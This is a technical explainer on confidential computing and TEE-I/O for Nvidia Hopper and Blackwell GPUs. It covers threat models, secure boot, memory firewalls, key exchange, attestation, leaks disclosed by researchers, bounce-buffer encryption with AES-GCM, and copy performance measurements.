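# Confidential computing and TEE-I/O on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs

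## What confidential computing protects and how it reached Nvidia GPUs

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that prevent a computer's operator from reading or altering what a program is working on. A hospital can use it to process patient records on a rented server, and an AI company can use it to run a model in somebody else's data centre. Intel and AMD first built it into server processors. Nvidia added it to its graphics processing units (GPUs), which train and run most large AI models, with the Hopper generation in 2023 and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. On a Blackwell GPU, it is a setting called confidential mode, or CC mode in Nvidia's documents.

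AI developers want confidential mode mainly to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. People who work on AI governance hope the same chips could give outsiders proof of what a data centre has been computing.

### Data in use

Disk encryption protects stored files, and protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, protect data in transit. Neither protects data while a program is using it. Processors normally work on unencrypted data, so the program must first decrypt its data into memory, where anyone who controls the machine can read it. On a rented server, that includes the cloud company's administrators. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines (VMs) for different customers, can also read the data, and so can any intruder who has taken over the hypervisor or an administrator's account.

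The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based attested Trusted Execution Environment". Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) uses the same definition. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. "Attested" means that the hardware can sign evidence of which chip, firmware and configuration are running. A remote customer needs this evidence to tell a real TEE from an operator's imitation.

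Nvidia's GPUs work with one kind of TEE, the confidential VM. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory and isolates it from the host. The hypervisor still starts and stops the VM and allots it processor time, but it cannot see the data inside. Everything within the VM must still be trusted, including the guest operating system, the drivers and the software that serves the model. The TEE does not protect against a bug or backdoor in any of these.

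Two technologies create such VMs on the processors that Nvidia supports:

- **Intel TDX** (Trust Domain Extensions) places a small module, signed by Intel, between the hypervisor and the protected VMs, which Intel calls trust domains. The hypervisor has to go through this module to create or manage a trust domain. The processor encrypts each domain's memory under its own key and records a measurement, a cryptographic hash, of what the domain contained at the start. A customer can check that measurement from afar before sending any secrets.
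- **AMD SEV-SNP** builds on an older AMD feature, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts each VM's memory under a key that a separate security processor on the chip holds. Encryption alone leaves an opening, because a hypervisor that cannot read a page of memory may still overwrite it, put back an old copy or map it to the wrong address. Secure Nested Paging, the SNP part, adds a table of which VM owns each physical page, and the processor consults the table before it allows a write.

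The difference between plain SEV and SEV-SNP matters in practice to GPU customers. Nertney and Mandakolathur require only that AMD processors support SEV, and they recommend SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they name SEV-SNP as the feature confidential mode relies on.

### Why the GPU has to be inside the boundary

A confidential VM on its own protects data in the server's main memory but not on the GPU, where most of the AI work happens. The server copies the model's weights into the GPU's memory, then sends the user's prompt. As the GPU processes the prompt, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, which can reveal a good deal about the text. On an ordinary GPU, all of this data is unencrypted, and a hypervisor can read it as freely as it reads unprotected server memory.

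The CPU also blocks all devices from a confidential VM's private memory by default, because a malicious device could otherwise bypass the isolation. An unmodified GPU therefore cannot fetch its work from that memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two solutions. Software can pass encrypted copies through a bounce buffer, a region of shared, unprotected host memory, or TEE-I/O can extend the VM's protection to the GPU so that it can read private memory directly.

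A bus analyser can also tap the copper wiring of PCI Express, the link between CPU and GPU. Engineers routinely use these analysers to debug new chips. NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between GPUs, carries just as much of the model's working data.

### How a language model uses the hardware

How much of that data moves, and how often, depends on how a language model runs. The CPU directs the GPU through kernel launches, each of which is a command to run one function, or kernel, such as a matrix multiplication. A single pass through a large model can take hundreds of launches, and in confidential computing each command has to travel from the VM to the GPU without the host reading or changing it.

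A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so the GPU does a large amount of arithmetic at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each decode step requires little arithmetic, but the GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory again, so small fixed delays matter more than they do in prefill.

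The model keeps a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation at every step. The cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. If each layer keeps a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each per token, at two bytes a number, a model with 80 layers needs 2 × 1,024 × 2 × 80 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. When GPU memory runs short, serving software can move part of the cache to the host and fetch it later. The cache encodes the conversation, so it needs the same protection as the prompt.

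Large models also don't fit on a single GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes of memory before any cache, and the common version of the H100, the main Hopper GPU, has 80. Tensor parallelism, one way to divide the work, splits the matrices within each layer. With eight GPUs, the product *XA* becomes *X*₁*A*₁ + *X*₂*A*₂ + … + *X*₈*A*₈, and each GPU computes one term. The GPUs then perform an all-reduce, which adds up their partial results and gives each GPU the total. This usually takes two all-reduces per layer, or 160 for every token that an 80-layer model generates. Training also uses all-reduces to combine the weight corrections that different GPUs compute.

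Expert parallelism suits models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, so a token's activations travel to the GPU that holds the chosen expert and then back. Under either scheme, data derived from the user's prompt constantly crosses between GPUs. Serving the largest models confidentially therefore requires a mode that spans several GPUs and addresses the security of the links between them.

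### Nvidia's threat model

Nertney and Mandakolathur set three goals for confidential mode. The host should be unable to read the code and data in the VM, and unable to alter them. Someone who fits an interposer, a probe inserted into the connection between two components, on the PCI Express or memory bus should learn nothing from it.

From these goals they derive a list of attacks that the design is supposed to withstand:

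- software attacks
- basic physical attacks
- software rollback, in which an operator reinstalls an older version with known flaws
- cryptographic attacks
- rollback and replay of data

Software attacks include a hypervisor reading memory, as well as less obvious methods. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small second computer that gives technicians remote access to almost everything in the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the controller's access to customer data and lets it read only general information about the card's health. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, because someone watching them might infer what the customer is running. In a replay attack, an attacker could, for example, record an encrypted message confirming that a password is correct and resend it later without ever decrypting it.

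Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope. Excluding denial of service does little to weaken secrecy. An operator can always cut the power or the network, but the hypervisor cannot access the encryption keys, and the hardware destroys them when the VM closes or the GPU resets. Excluding sophisticated physical attacks is harder to assess, because Nertney and Mandakolathur don't say how expensive or skilled an attack must be before it is no longer basic. Their clearest example of a basic attack is the interposer, and researchers have since used home-built interposers on server memory to break confidential VMs. This vagueness may be tolerable for a customer worried about a curious administrator, but it is much less tolerable for a developer whose weights are in a building that a hostile state controls.

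The threat model does not include Nvidia as an adversary. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the customer has to trust Nvidia's code and its protection of the signing keys, as well as Intel's or AMD's. Outsiders have limited means of checking whether that trust is justified. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a reconstruction of the system by independent researchers, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

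### From Ampere to Blackwell

Nvidia's first attempt at confidential computing on GPUs adapted a protected region of memory that its GPUs already used to prevent the copying of decoded Hollywood movies. Its engineers applied the idea to computing on the A100, a GPU of the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. Nvidia called the feature Ampere Protected Memory and tested it with Microsoft in a private preview on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI* explains that the feature encrypted data moving between the CPU and GPU and decrypted it only inside an enclave on the GPU. It kept data secret but not code, and it could not prevent tampering with either.

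The H100 was the first GPU to fully support confidential computing. Nvidia opened the feature to early users in July 2023. The first general release came in February 2024 with version 12.4 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs, according to the company's release notes (2024). That release supported one GPU per confidential VM. Support for eight came with Protected PCIe, a Hopper mode that Nvidia's *Confidential Compute* dates to April 2025. When Nvidia announced the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Hopper customers who needed several GPUs therefore had to accept unencrypted data on the links between them.

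| Mode | GPUs in one confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Generally available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper single-GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | None | February 2024 (driver 550) |
| Hopper Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 NVSwitch chips that connect them | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Unencrypted | April 2025 (driver 570) |
| Blackwell single-GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer; TEE-I/O in the design | None | August 2025 for the B200 (driver 580) |
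| Blackwell multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer; TEE-I/O in the design | Encrypted in hardware | 2026; users had it working with driver 590 |

Some of Nvidia's documents on Blackwell describe the design, and others describe the software that customers could install. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur presented multi-GPU operation with encrypted NVLink as a current mode. But release notes that Nvidia (2025) issued the same month limit each confidential VM to one GPU, a restriction that Nvidia called temporary, and exclude all direct communication between GPUs. The notes list single-GPU mode as generally available on the B200, Blackwell's main data-centre GPU, and add support for the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell server card. Similarly, the white paper includes TEE-I/O among the options for Blackwell but, some pages later, describes its use as still to come.

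Multi-GPU support arrived with later drivers. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer complained that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. The customer was told that an upcoming release would enable it for the B200, and later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were running with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. That is one user's report, but Nvidia's documentation also lists multi-GPU support. The *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, a tested design for running protected workloads under the Kubernetes cluster software, include the B200 in single- and multi-GPU form from version 1.0.0. That version dates from spring 2026 at the earliest, because it depends on release 26.3.1 of another Nvidia component, which the company numbers by year and month.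 Version 1.1.0 added the B300, an enhanced B200, in both forms.

These modes restrict how an operator can divide a server. In the container architecture, every GPU on a host has to be in confidential mode, and a multi-GPU workload has to take all of them in one VM. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* also rules out MIG and vGPU, the company's two methods of sharing one GPU among several customers, so a customer gets either one whole GPU or the whole server.

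Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists only AMD and Intel processors as hosts. It omits a large part of the Blackwell range, including the GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs to Nvidia's own Grace CPUs. Nvidia says the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, provides rack-scale protection, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in a single security domain. A developer whose model needs more than eight Blackwell GPUs has no documented way to put them all inside one confidential VM.

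### Who offered it at the end of 2026

The large clouds lagged behind the hardware. In autumn 2026, Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* listed two machine types that accept a GPU in confidential mode: one with a single H100, available in three zones, and one with the Blackwell-based RTX PRO 6000, available in 36. It listed no confidential B200 machine, and neither of the two types supports clusters of several machines. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) had announced the RTX PRO 6000 machines as a preview in June. Those machines use AMD SEV, whereas the H100 machines use Intel TDX (Google Cloud, *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*). The RTX PRO 6000 machines therefore lack the SNP protection that Nvidia recommends against tampering with memory.

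In 2026, Microsoft described Azure's confidential GPU series as still using the H100 with AMD processors. On 17 November, the company announced a technology preview on Blackwell's rack-scale successor, in *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026).

Customers who wanted the larger Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode had to use smaller providers or run their own servers. Yin and Wang (2026), of the confidential-computing company Phala, tested a B300 server under Intel TDX. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential inference, published Blackwell benchmarks, also using TDX. According to Nvidia, Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode to protect model weights on customers' premises.

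On 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a deployment option for AI laboratories that rent entire servers, according to the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). The laboratory controls the host and all its software, with no confidential VM in between. According to Nvidia, the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary, while the laboratory's own host software and administrators are inside it. The option is therefore designed to protect against a dishonest infrastructure owner, but the laboratory must guard against dishonest employees itself.

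The most prominent user of confidential Blackwell GPUs is Apple, which in June 2026 extended Private Cloud Compute, the service behind the heavier features of Apple Intelligence, to Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, name Blackwell GPUs and Intel TDX as part of its foundation. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company does not rely solely on confidential computing to protect against attackers with privileged access outside the VM. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust for components that could leak user data if compromised.

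## How a Blackwell GPU starts and isolates a confidential session

Before a Blackwell GPU runs confidential work, it restarts in confidential mode, loads firmware that Nvidia has signed, agrees on encryption keys with the driver in a confidential VM, and supplies evidence of its identity and state. When the session ends, the GPU wipes its memory and destroys the keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur outline this sequence for both Hopper and Blackwell, but they don't explain which parts of the chip carry it out.

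Most of the public detail comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who worked without Nvidia's specifications. They modified the two Nvidia drivers whose source code is public so that the drivers logged their exchanges with the GPU. They also substituted their own copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, to catch cryptographic operations in Nvidia's closed software, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. All their experiments used the H100, a Hopper GPU, in a server with AMD processors, so their measurements describe Hopper. What they report about Blackwell comes from driver code and Nvidia's announcements.

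Four parts of the GPU do most of the security work:

| Part | Role on the H100, according to Gu and colleagues | Public information on Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Boots first and checks the GSP's firmware | Driver code contains a second route, through SEC2 |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees session keys with the driver | Nvidia describes the same key exchange with "firmware running in the GPU" |
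| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, verifies signed commands and wipes memory | Driver code suggests a larger role in booting |
| Copy engines | Encrypt data leaving protected memory; decrypt and check data entering it | Nvidia describes the same function under the name DMA engines |

### Setting the mode

The server's operator turns on confidential mode with a software tool on the host or through the baseboard management controller. The GPU stores the setting in a small attached memory chip and applies it at the next reset.

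The customer wants protection from this operator, but at this stage the operator can leave the mode off or select a developer mode with weaker protection. The customer finds out only from the attestation evidence later in the sequence.

### Booting signed firmware

After the reset, the GPU builds a chain of trust, in which each component checks the signature on the next one's firmware before running it. The chain has to start with something nobody can change, which on Nvidia's GPUs is the on-die root of trust. This relies on code in read-only memory and a secret key that Nvidia burns into fuses when it makes the chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), a Blackwell GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. The GPU uses the secret key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports.

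On the H100, the FSP comes first. Its read-only boot code checks the FSP's firmware, and on boards that carry a separate security controller from the chipmaker Microchip, that controller checks it too. The GSP is next, and the driver in the confidential VM supplies its firmware. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the steps:

1. The driver unpacks two pieces of firmware, a first-stage loader and the GSP's main program, and puts them in unprotected host memory.
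2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies the signature and lets the loader run.
4. The loader reserves space in GPU memory, copies the main program there and verifies it.
5. The GSP starts the main program.

The host can read the firmware in unprotected memory, but Nvidia already distributes it with the driver. If the host alters the firmware, the signature no longer matches. The GPU copies the firmware out of host memory before checking it, because otherwise the host could swap the firmware between the check and the copy. Once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

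The GSP then starts SEC2, but the researchers couldn't observe this step because it happens inside the chip. In the driver code they found that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also start the GSP, by a process much like the FSP's. They think Nvidia is moving its early security functions into SEC2. Accounts of Hopper already differ on which processor does what. In *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference in spring 2023 by Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers, the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, whereas in Nvidia's patents SEC2 does both. Customers have to trust both processors, so the difference does not change their security.

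A valid signature shows that Nvidia released the firmware. The firmware may still contain vulnerabilities, or Nvidia may since have revoked it, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the study. Secure boot alone cannot rule out either problem, which is another reason for attestation.

### Fencing off the GPU's memory

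The host can use PCI Express to access an ordinary GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that configure the chip. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks this access to most of the registers and to the protected region of memory.

The protected region can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. The model's weights, the prompts and the KV cache belong there, and the GPU processes them unencrypted at full speed. On Hopper, a second firewall stops other GPUs from reaching the region over NVLink.

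The GPU also restricts its own processors. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore cannot directly write the weights into memory that the host can read. Data leaves through the copy engines, which encrypt whatever they move from protected to unprotected memory. They use 256-bit AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect any alteration. Sender and receiver each keep a count of messages and use it in the encryption. If an attacker resends an old message, the count no longer matches and the check fails.

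Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on the H100's control registers by acting as a hostile host. Their program read the whole 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads, or roughly 333,000 locations, returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, and 99.78% of all reads returned zero. Those 1,042 locations may be harmless, since the operator still needs some registers to manage the card, but Nvidia doesn't publish what they do. The researchers have asked it to. The scan tested only reads, so it doesn't show which registers a host could still write to.

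### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts everything it writes to its memory chips, as a CPU does for a confidential VM, or relies on the firewalls alone to protect them. Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor inside the same sealed package.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) states that the H100 leaves HBM unencrypted and that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduces HBM encryption. The paper cites no source for the B100 claim, and its experiments included no Blackwell GPU because no cloud then offered the B100 in confidential mode.

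In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Tinfoil engineers Verma and Drean (2026) give the opposite account. They write that the system encrypts CPU memory, the PCI Express link and, from Blackwell on, NVLink, but leaves HBM unencrypted. They ran a server with eight B300 GPUs, but their tests measured speed, which cannot directly show whether data in HBM is encrypted.

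Nvidia's documents support Tinfoil's account. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but the otherwise very similar entry for the B200 does not include this statement. Nvidia's 2026 overview of Blackwell's protections mentions NVLink encryption for the B200 and B300 but not HBM encryption. Nvidia would have little reason to omit HBM encryption when promoting its security features if these GPUs supported it.

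The difference comes from the position of the memory. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are outside the GPU's package, so an attacker could probe the wiring that connects them to the GPU. HBM is inside the package, so an attacker would have to cut the package open to reach its wiring. Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 protects its HBM with access control rather than encryption because Nvidia's threat model excludes opening the package. Nvidia applies the same threat model to Blackwell.

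The evidence therefore suggests that the B200 and B300 protect HBM with access control but do not encrypt it, while the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its external memory. The claim that Blackwell encrypts HBM is probably wrong. An explicit statement from Nvidia about Blackwell's HBM would be better evidence than these omissions.

Because the HBM is unencrypted, an attacker who managed to probe the inside of a working package could read a customer's model weights directly. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Unencrypted memory also makes it harder to remove data after a session. A device that encrypts its memory can make old data unreadable by destroying one key, but a GPU with unencrypted HBM has to erase the data itself.

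### Agreeing the keys

The driver in the confidential VM now opens an SPDM session with the GSP. All their messages pass through hardware and software that the host controls, so they use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange to agree on a secret. In its classic form, both sides know two public numbers, *g* and *p*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder modulo *p*, which gives both *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*. The host can see both messages, but if the numbers are large enough, it has no practical way to calculate this shared secret.

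The driver also needs proof that it is talking to a genuine Nvidia chip, because this exchange alone would not stop the host from posing as the GPU. The fused key and its certificate provide that proof.

From the shared secret, the two sides derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on the H100:

- **GSP:** six keys, covering commands, memory transfers and reports of memory faults.
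- **SEC2:** six keys, for encrypting or signing what the CPU sends it. User programs, the operating system's drivers and memory wiping each have their own pair.
- **Copy engines:** 32 keys. The H100 has eight logical copy engines, and each has separate keys for the two directions of traffic and for user programs and drivers (8 × 2 × 2).

The total for Blackwell may differ, since it depends on the number of copy engines.

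Nvidia's documents conflict on how long the keys last. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the software replaces them automatically, but in release notes from the same month, Nvidia states that Blackwell's single-GPU mode did not yet support key rotation. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode also lacked key rotation, and Nvidia warned that an attacker with full control of the host in that mode could collect encrypted traffic and try to break it or the key. It advised shutting down the confidential VM and starting it again, which creates new keys.

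### Admitting work

At this point the GPU has an encrypted connection to the VM, but the driver does not yet send it any work. The customer first obtains a signed attestation report from the GPU and checks it against Nvidia's reference values. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs can run only after this check succeeds.

According to Nvidia's release notes, the driver waits only for a setting called the GPU-Ready bit, which can be set by Nvidia's attestation software or by hand. The bit therefore shows that someone inside the VM approved the GPU, but not that the GPU passed attestation. This is enough for a customer who controls the VM and does the check properly. An outside party, such as a model developer sending its weights to someone else's VM, has to verify the attestation report independently. Nvidia recommends releasing secrets such as model decryption keys only after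 verification.

### Debugging tools and developer mode

Attackers can use the tools built into chips and servers for inspecting them, so confidential mode closes JTAG, a standard electrical interface for debugging chips. It also turns off the performance counters and restricts the baseboard management controller. In the Hopper design that Delignat-Lavaud and Rogers presented, the management path has limited access to the GPU, for actions such as resetting it.

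Without the counters, developers cannot profile a program in detail to find out why it runs slowly. In the August 2025 release, even CUDA's standard function for measuring the time between two points in a GPU program did not work in confidential mode.

For this reason Nvidia provides a developer mode, CC-DevTools. It turns the performance counters back on but keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers, so a program behaves much as it would in full confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not list JTAG or the management controller among what it re-enables.

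The operator chooses whether the GPU runs in developer mode. In that mode, the GPU-Ready bit is already set, so the driver accepts work without any approval. A customer who skipped attestation would see a working, encrypted GPU and might not realise that developer mode had exposed the counters. Nvidia says that a GPU in developer mode clearly reports its mode and fails attestation.

### What the host can still observe

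While the GPU works, the driver sends it commands through shared memory that the host can read. Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic on the H100 to see how well the encryption covered them.

The clearest leak was in the driver's commands to the GSP. The researchers captured these commands, identified them using 1,588 command codes from Nvidia's software development kit, and then looked at the same memory from the hypervisor. The contents of each command were encrypted, but the headers, the queue positions and a table of memory addresses were not. The table was easy to find because its first entry is its own address, so an attacker can search memory page by page for one that starts this way. Gu and colleagues add that a count in the unencrypted header can sometimes reveal the type of command with high accuracy.

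A hostile host might also alter the queue positions, making the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and recommend that Nvidia encrypt the queue information along with the commands.

An observer could also use timing to tell large memory transfers between the driver and the GSP from small ones, but not to learn what they contained. The team recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took similar amounts of time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

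The system that moves data automatically between CPU and GPU memory has stronger protection. SEC2 first verifies a set of signed commands, which open 16 pairs of channels. One channel in each pair decrypts later commands into protected memory and runs them there, and the other tracks their progress. But SEC2's own command queue stays unprotected in shared memory, so a host could redirect SEC2 to a false set of commands. SEC2 should reject these because they lack a valid signature. In their 2025 version, Gu and colleagues therefore treat this as a denial-of-service attack, which Nvidia's threat model excludes.

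These findings show that a host can learn something about the pattern of activity and may be able to interfere with it, but none of them exposed prompts or model weights. The team reported all of them to Nvidia. The team tested with the 550 and 570 drivers, but confidential mode on the B200 requires a later one, so the same leaks may or may not exist on Blackwell.

### Wiping the GPU

SEC2 erases memory during the session as well as at the end. Whenever the driver frees pages that need wiping, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite them. The driver does not encrypt these commands, so the host can read them, but the signatures prevent the host from changing them. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so its completion signal is unprotected and a host could tamper with it.

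The final wipe cannot depend on the customer's software shutting down properly, because the operator can detach the GPU at any moment and assign it to another VM. When the GPU resets, SEC2 deletes the session keys and clears the memory before any of it becomes visible to the rest of the server. The H100 also requires a reset before it will open a new SPDM session, so customers run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded while the GPU is idle. Without it, the driver would unload, the keys would be lost and the GPU would have to start the whole sequence again.

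### What the researchers could not inspect

The biggest gap in the study concerns CUDA. Model weights, users' data and the GPU programs that process them all pass through CUDA's runtime and user-level driver, whose source code Nvidia does not publish. Gu and colleagues saw this software fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which suggests that it encrypts the data as Nvidia describes, but they could not follow what it did with the keys afterwards. Their summary of the six kinds of traffic lists both the secrecy and the integrity of CUDA's traffic as unknown.

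The firmware on the GPU's security processors is closed too. The researchers had to infer what SEC2 does from patents and from the messages that reach it, and they could not determine how Nvidia installs or updates its firmware. Attestation can show that a GPU is running the firmware Nvidia released, but not that the firmware does what Nvidia says.

The team's server also did not support multi-GPU operation or TEE-I/O, so the study discusses both only in concept. The team therefore did not test encrypted NVLink or direct access to a VM's private memory, Blackwell's main additions to confidential computing.

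## Traffic between CPU and GPU: bounce buffers and TEE-I/O

After approving the GPU, the VM sends it weights, prompts and commands over PCI Express and receives generated tokens back. Current software protects this traffic with bounce buffers, which TEE-I/O is intended to replace.

### One copy through a bounce buffer

Suppose a program in the confidential VM wants to move a block of weights to the GPU. Because the GPU can't reach the VM's private memory, the copy takes four steps:

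1. Nvidia's software in the VM reads a piece of the data from private memory, and a CPU core encrypts it.
2. The software writes the encrypted piece, together with an authentication tag, into a bounce buffer in shared memory.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the piece over PCI Express by direct memory access (DMA), which means that the device reads the memory itself without the CPU passing it each byte.
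4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the piece and stores it in the GPU's protected memory.

Results return by the reverse route: the copy engine encrypts them and the CPU decrypts them. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically, also uses this route.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) attached a probe to OpenSSL's decryption function on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They then copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the VM. The probe recorded 17,505 calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. The sender therefore splits a large copy into messages of about half a megabyte and encrypts and tags each one separately.

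The same study found that SWIOTLB, Linux's general-purpose bounce buffer, handled the VM's disk and network traffic on the B200 server but never the GPU's. Nvidia's driver manages its own buffers, so enlarging SWIOTLB should not speed up GPU copies. Verma and Drean, however, give SWIOTLB as an example of the staging area for GPU traffic.

### How AES-GCM protects each message

AES-GCM takes the 256-bit session key *K*, a 96-bit initialization vector (IV) that must be different for every message, and the data to protect. It produces encrypted data and a tag.

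AES alone is a function *E* that scrambles one 16-byte block under the key. GCM doesn't apply it to the data directly. It scrambles a sequence of counter values and combines the results with the data. If the message consists of the blocks *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, each encrypted block is

*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ *E*(*K*, IV ‖ *i* + 1)

where ‖ joins the IV to a 32-bit block counter, and ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The receiver generates the same scrambled counters and applies ⊕ again, which cancels them out and leaves the data.

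This hides the data but doesn't stop anyone from changing it. If the host flips one bit of *C*ᵢ, the same bit of *P*ᵢ flips after decryption, so a host that knew the layout of the weights could alter chosen values. The tag prevents this. The sender treats the encrypted blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret point that depends on the key, and masks the result with one more scrambled counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Without the key, the host has practically no chance of finding a valid tag for altered data.

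The IV makes identical messages encrypt to different ciphertext, so the host can't tell when the VM sends the same data twice. It also contains the message count used to detect replayed messages. The receiver uses its own copy of the count instead of accepting the sender's, so the check also fails if the host drops or reorders messages.

GCM fails badly if a sender uses an IV twice with the same key. The two messages share the same scrambled counters, so an eavesdropper who XORs the ciphertexts gets *C* ⊕ *C*′ = *P* ⊕ *P*′. If the first message held weights from a public model, the eavesdropper could XOR out those weights and read the second message. Reusing an IV also helps an attacker work out the secret point and forge tags.

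### Why the keys need replacing

One reason to rotate keys is that the counter eventually runs out. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages, which a GPU copying 10 gigabytes per second in half-megabyte messages would need more than 10¹⁷ years to reach. But Nvidia warns in its August 2025 release notes that IV exhaustion can crash applications in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, so the usable counter must be much smaller. Nvidia describes the IV as deterministic, which in the GCM standard means that it has a fixed part that identifies the sender and a part that counts messages. Only the counting part limits the number of messages. If it had 32 bits, continuous copying at the same speed and message size would exhaust it in about two and a half days, and smaller messages would exhaust it sooner.

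The other reason is that heavy use slowly weakens a key. Under one key, AES never turns two different inputs into the same output, whereas random blocks would occasionally repeat. An observer with enough traffic can look for this difference. After *n* blocks, the observer's advantage over guessing is at most about *n*²/2¹²⁹. To keep it below one in four billion (2⁻³²), the sender should stop at roughly 2⁴⁸·⁵ blocks, or 6.4 petabytes, which takes about a week of continuous copying at 10 gigabytes per second. Passing this limit reduces the safety margin but doesn't reveal the key or the data. Nvidia advises customers to decide for themselves how much advantage to allow an attacker.

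Blackwell lacked key rotation in August 2025, and it is unclear whether it supports it now. Nvidia's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), the notes for a driver released on 3 August 2026, don't mention rotation. But the notes cover all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and contain little about confidential mode, so the omission is only weak evidence that Blackwell still lacks it. Customers who can't confirm that their driver rotates keys can restart the confidential VM periodically, as Nvidia advised for Protected PCIe.

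### How fast the copies run

On the B200 server, Asad and Grunseid measured copies of different sizes with confidential mode on. The times in the third column follow from their rates:

| Size of copy | Rate (GB/s) | Time per copy | Share of one CPU core spent on encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | about 31 µs | 9% |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | about 35 µs | 9% |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | about 53 µs | 28% |
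| 1 MB | 7.21 | about 145 µs | 50% |
| 16 MB | 9.41 | about 1.8 ms | 75% |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | about 7 ms | 77% |

Large copies level off near 10 GB/s because a CPU core has to encrypt every byte. Even using the processor's AES instructions, a single core could encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s, and the copies reached 72% of that limit.

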